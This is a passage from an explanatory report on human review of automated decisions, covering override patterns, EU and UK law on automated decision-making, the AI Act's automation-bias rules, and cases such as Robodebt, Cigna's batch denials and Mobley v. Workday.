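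This approach needs no experiment, but it has its own selection problem. A lenient judge may release different kinds of people from those a stricter judge would release next, and nobody learns how defendants whom every judge detains would have behaved if released. Grimon and Mills cite the study as evidence of questionable overrides, but also as evidence that experts can partly correct an algorithm's biases with information it lacks. Both can be true if some judges use their discretion well and others don't.

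Overrides can also make decisions less equal. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise a 2019 study of bail in Kentucky, where the racial gap in incarceration grew after judges began to receive risk scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often. Judges also overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In Allegheny County, by contrast, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that overrides added to racial inequality.

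The direction of an error can matter too. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research in Maryland on sentencing recommendations that contained human errors. Judges were more likely to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient for violent offences, and tended to discount those that were mistakenly harsh. The Greek teachers in the earlier grading experiment also corrected less of an error when it was lenient.

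An agency can look for patterns like these in its own log by comparing override rates for different groups at the same score, counting harsher and more lenient overrides separately. It can find a gap without knowing which decisions were right, but it would have to examine the cases to work out whether the gap reflects prejudice or relevant information missing from the score.

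## What laws, courts and investigations say about human review

Some legal protections apply only to fully automated decisions. An organisation can therefore benefit from adding a human reviewer, even one who changes nothing. Courts and regulators have to work out how much the reviewer must do before a decision no longer counts as fully automated.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An explanatory passage in the regulation gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. Organisations can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person,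 authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has made it harder to get around the word "solely" by arguing that a manager who clicks "reject" has taken some part in the decision. Its *Case C‑634/21* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, concerned a woman whom a lender had turned down after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

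The court had to check three conditions: whether there was a decision, whether it was based solely on automated processing, and whether it significantly affected the woman. It held that calculating the probability that someone will repay a loan can count as a "decision". Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated this probability automatically. On the third condition, the court relied on the referring German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. It therefore treated the score itself as the automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

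A court therefore now asks whether a person took part in producing the score, and a loan officer handling the application afterwards is not enough. The CJEU reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the credit agency would not have to explain its score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it generally doesn't know how the agency calculated it.

The ruling did not ban credit scoring. According to the court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the German court still had to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

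The same reasoning could apply to the invented employer if it bought its scores from a software company and rejected nearly everyone below the cut-off. The ruling concerned credit and relied partly on three parties being involved, so applying it to the employer is an inference. If the employer calculated the scores itself, the question would again be whether the manager was involved enough in the rejection.

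Refusal in "almost all cases" is weak evidence of how a bank reaches its decisions. Like a low override rate, it could mean that staff checked the scores and agreed with them, or that nobody checked. The CJEU didn't need to decide which was true, because the question it received was based on the premise that the bank drew strongly on the score. To show that its staff used their own judgment, a bank could have them assess some applicants without seeing the score, but Article 22 doesn't require this.

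When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, people can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. This safeguard helps only people who know about the decision and object to it. The reviewer also knows the system's decision before she starts, so she could anchor on it, as the reviewers in the experiments could.

### The AI Act's duty to enable awareness

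Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment and credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The developer must also enable the people overseeing the system "to remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They found little in its legislative history to explain why lawmakers included this bias and left out others, such as the tendency to distrust algorithms.

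The duty falls on the developer, but many causes of automation bias are outside its control. The developer can design the screen and write the instructions, while the employer sets the workload, trains the reviewers and decides whether they get into trouble for disagreeing with the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that these organisations should still have to make reviewers aware of the bias, as far as they control its causes.

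Laux and Ruschemeier think a developer should not be able to satisfy Article 14 with just a warning on the screen, because the article requires oversight to be effective. Evidence from experiments supports them. Doctors in Pakistan still made many more mistakes when ChatGPT's advice was wrong, even after 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate it.

The duty would be difficult to enforce because awareness is a state of mind. One bad decision doesn't prove that a reviewer deferred to the system, since she might have made the same mistake without it. Showing bias usually requires evidence from many decisions, and re-creating an organisation's review process as an experiment would probably cost too much for an ordinary court case.

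A court would also need to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring tool whose developer treats the results as unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. The tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. The developer would call this unfair, but the employer might disagree. With so few applicants, selecting one more woman would make the rates equal. EU discrimination law has relied less on statistics than on context and judges' intuition.

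Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that expert testimony is currently the only workable kind of proof. An expert could examine what the organisation told its reviewers about automation bias and check the time stamps on their decisions for signs of inattention. Laux and Ruschemeier also call testing the oversight process itself a possible "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers would impose the cost on every high-risk system. Planting errors for reviewers to find would be cheaper than re-creating the whole process. It would show how many wrong answers reviewers catch, which matters more to a rejected applicant than whether the reviewers were aware of their bias.

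Pressure to avoid automation bias could also lead reviewers to overrule the software too often. A developer worried about Article 14 might design its software to encourage overruling, while the organisation using the software and the people being assessed would suffer from the resulting mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the law's focus on over-reliance may reflect a choice to tolerate some human errors to keep people in charge.

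Article 6(3) exempts certain systems from these duties that would otherwise count as high-risk, and developers assess for themselves whether they qualify. One exemption covers software that is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". Laux and Ruschemeier object that people can still over-rely on a system that only supports their decision. Experiments in which reviewers judged first support this objection, since many reviewers gave up a correct answer after seeing a wrong one from the AI. The exemptions apply less widely in hiring, because the act treats any listed system that profiles people as high-risk.

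### Two people for one biometric match

The AI Act comes closest to requiring independent reviewers in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera to a database. Before an organisation acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm it.

Separate confirmation may still provide much less protection than two blind judgments, because both people know that the system has proposed a match. Suppose a reviewer who compared two faces without any suggestion would wrongly accept 5% of the false matches that the system proposes. Two independent blind reviewers would both accept only 0.25% of them. If each instead deferred to the system half the time, the pair would accept about 28% if they deferred on unrelated cases, and about 50% if they deferred on the same ones. One blind reviewer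 would do much better than either pair. (The 5% and the rate of deference are invented.)

The rule covers only matches, so nobody has to check the people whom the system failed to identify. This is reasonable if the main danger is that police stop the wrong person. An employer couldn't simply copy the rule, because having two people confirm every applicant who passed the filter would remove some unsuitable candidates but correct none of the 300 wrong exclusions. The employer would need two people to confirm each rejection.

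EU or national lawmakers can also waive the two-person rule in policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. These are some of the areas where a false match could do the most harm.

### When the EU rules apply

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The new dates are:

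| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, including those for recruitment, credit, biometrics and migration | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that lawmakers postponed the duties because the technical standards were late and countries were slow to set up national authorities. The new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear, so companies can't count on another extension.

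The act will cover systems already on the market by the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although a separate rule applies to systems intended for public authorities. An employer that buys a hiring tool in 2026 and never significantly changes it might therefore never have to meet the requirements on human oversight. But suppliers update their software often, so whether the requirements apply may depend on which updates count as significant.

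The Omnibus also softened a general duty to train staff. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, where previously they had to ensure a sufficient level of it. People who oversee high-risk systems must still have the necessary competence. Article 22 of the GDPR continues to apply, and Laux and Ruschemeier argue that an organisation could comply fully with the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under Article 22. Europe's data-protection authorities have suggested that qualified human oversight could help an organisation comply with Article 22. After SCHUFA, however, a trained overseer may not be enough if that person nearly always follows the score.

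### The UK and California

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. This part of the act took effect in February 2026.

The act also relaxed the general restriction on automated decisions, so organisations can now make many more of them if they tell people, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The amount of human involvement can therefore determine whether a decision is lawful in the EU, while in the UK it more often determines whether the organisation owes the person these safeguards.

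The act does not define "meaningful" in detail. Under the ICO's guidance on AI, which predates the act, reviewers should play an active part, weigh the system's recommendation against other information, and have the authority and competence to go against it. If they routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. The manager who only glances at red-rated candidates would fail this test.

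That is a better test than a refusal rate because it distinguishes a reviewer who reads the applications from one who doesn't. But it would not detect anchoring. A manager could read every application carefully, write sensible notes and still miss most of the wrong exclusions because she saw the word "reject" first. The ICO's guidance suggests giving reviewers deliberately misleading cases to see whether they disagree with the system, which could reveal anchoring.

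California's privacy regulations take a similar approach to the UK's. Under them, human involvement means that someone knows how to interpret the system's output, reviews it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A business that meets all three conditions avoids the duties that apply when a system replaces human decision-making. The regulations took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

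Neither the European nor the Californian rules require reviewers to judge a case before seeing the system's answer, set a minimum time per case, or require anyone to check a random sample of rejections. The AI Act and the Californian regulations do explicitly mention reviewers' authority, but granting authority formally doesn't ensure that reviewers use it. Polish job-centre clerks had such authority and rarely used it, partly because they feared repercussions.

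### Filling the gaps without fixing one workflow

The EDPS paper on human oversight covers most of what the laws leave out, although it offers no legal interpretation and is not binding. It recommends giving reviewers enough time and ensuring they can overrule the system without fear of consequences. It suggests that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were deciding by itself. It also recommends that auditors consider whether reviewers should make their own judgment before they see the system's output.

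For important decisions, the EDPS describes two ways of adding a second person. The second person can review the first person's decision, or both can judge the case at the same time without knowing each other's answers. Neither arrangement guarantees that either person works without seeing the system's output, so an organisation would have to add that condition itself.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is cautious about sampling because reviewers often check the sample after decisions have taken effect, when the harm may already be done, and because people outside the sample get no review. An employer could avoid the first problem by checking a sample before sending any rejection letters. The EDPS also proposes sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. That should find more errors, but the employer would still need some randomly chosen cases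 to learn how often the system is wrong when its confidence is high.

Airport security offers a model for keeping reviewers alert. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts images of fictional threats, such as weapons, into X-ray scans at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells the operator whether she caught them. The experiments on planted errors described earlier lacked this feedback. The EDPS gives no figures for how much the method helps, and images of weapons are easier to make than realistic job applications.

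The EDPS rejects any "one-size-fits-all model", and Laux and Ruschemeier warn that fixing particular measures in advance for every use would miss important differences between uses. In the MASAI breast-screening trial, radiologists saw the AI's score from the start and still found more cancers with far fewer readings. A law requiring two blind reviewers for every decision would have prohibited this workflow, which seems to work well. Such a law could also make reviewing low-stakes decisions so expensive that organisations stopped doing it.

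This is a good argument against prescribing one workflow, but a weaker one against requiring evidence that the chosen workflow catches errors. A law could let organisations decide when reviewers see the output, but still require them to test how many known errors those reviewers catch and to check a random sample of rejections. Laux and Ruschemeier make a less demanding proposal, that the technical standards under the AI Act refer to the latest research on automation bias, perhaps with a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. Organisations would then have to keep up as the evidence changed. A checklist would take less work than testing, but an organisation could complete it without learning whether its own reviewers notice mistakes.

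### Reviews that took seconds

Australia's Robodebt scheme is one of the clearest cases of human review in name only. Between 2016 and 2019, an automated system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices where they differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices and could in theory overrule the system. The European Data Protection Supervisor reports that investigations found many staff processed notices without a proper check, partly because performance targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy.

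In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna considered acceptable for that diagnosis, and doctors then signed off on denials of the mismatched claims in batches. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took about ten seconds to approve 50 denials.

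Cigna disputed the report, describing the system as simple sorting software, without AI, that helped it pay for common, low-cost procedures faster. Nobody can judge in 1.2 seconds whether a patient had an unusual reason for needing a test, though it may well be possible to confirm that two codes don't match without opening the patient's file. At 1.2 seconds each, the invented employer's reviewer would finish all 6,000 rejected applications in two hours, compared with 200 hours at two minutes each.

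Time stamps are therefore useful mainly for showing that reviewers didn't read the material, as an average of 1.2 seconds does. An average of two minutes doesn't prove that a reviewer thought for herself. A short review can also be appropriate. In the Scottish breast-screening study, senior radiologists spent 30 seconds or less on most of the scans the AI had flagged, and they had good reasons for many of their dismissals.

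Patients sued Cigna, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of the case to continue. The judge ruled only that the allegations in that part, if true, could support a legal claim. Since January 2025, California has prohibited health insurers from letting an algorithm deny care as medically unnecessary. A licensed clinician has to make that decision after considering the patient's medical history and circumstances. The law sets no minimum review time, but a doctor who signed 50 denials in ten seconds would struggle to show that she had considered each patient's history and circumstances.

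In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, another American insurer, over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that the company used these estimates to cut off care and overrule patients' doctors. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide for planning care.

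The best-known number in this lawsuit is the 90% error rate that the plaintiffs allege, based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both figures are right, then of every 100,000 denials, 200 are appealed and 180 of those are reversed. The error rate among the other 99,800 can't be inferred from these appeals, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The 90% is worrying, but it isn't an estimate of the tool's error rate, which could be estimated by reviewing a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed.

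In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth, largely because federal Medicare law takes precedence over them. He let the plaintiffs continue with claims that the company had broken its contract and its duty of good faith. The contract described decisions by clinical staff and physicians, so the dispute is partly about whether they made those decisions.

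### Immigration and hiring

In the UK, the Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases to recommend which cases officials should act on and how. The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about the tool after a long freedom-of-information dispute. According to press reports on these documents in November 2024, officials have to explain in writing why they reject a recommendation but can accept one by clicking a button.

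In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, a similar imbalance made online workers miss more errors. The explanations could still help the Home Office find faults in the tool. The department could keep that benefit and remove the imbalance by also asking officials to explain a random share of the recommendations they accept.

The Home Office says that the tool only helps to organise work and that an official reviews every recommendation. Privacy International complained to the ICO in August 2025, alleging that the tool breaches data-protection law. The documents are good evidence of how the software was designed, but they don't show how often officials accept a wrong recommendation.

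Human involvement is also central to *Mobley v. Workday*, an American lawsuit about hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and was rejected every time. He claims that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and argues that its customers control their own hiring decisions, which is similar to the argument SCHUFA made about its banks.

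In July 2024, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers if, as Mobley alleged, they had delegated to Workday the job of rejecting or recommending candidates. In May 2025, she provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age-discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. The rulings mean that a software company can't get a case like this dismissed at the start just by arguing that its customers make the final decision.

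Mobley alleged in his complaint that he received one rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. The judge considered this a plausible sign that no person had made the decision, though the employer could also have rejected him for failing a simple yes-or-no requirement. The employer's records should show why he was rejected and whether anyone opened his application.
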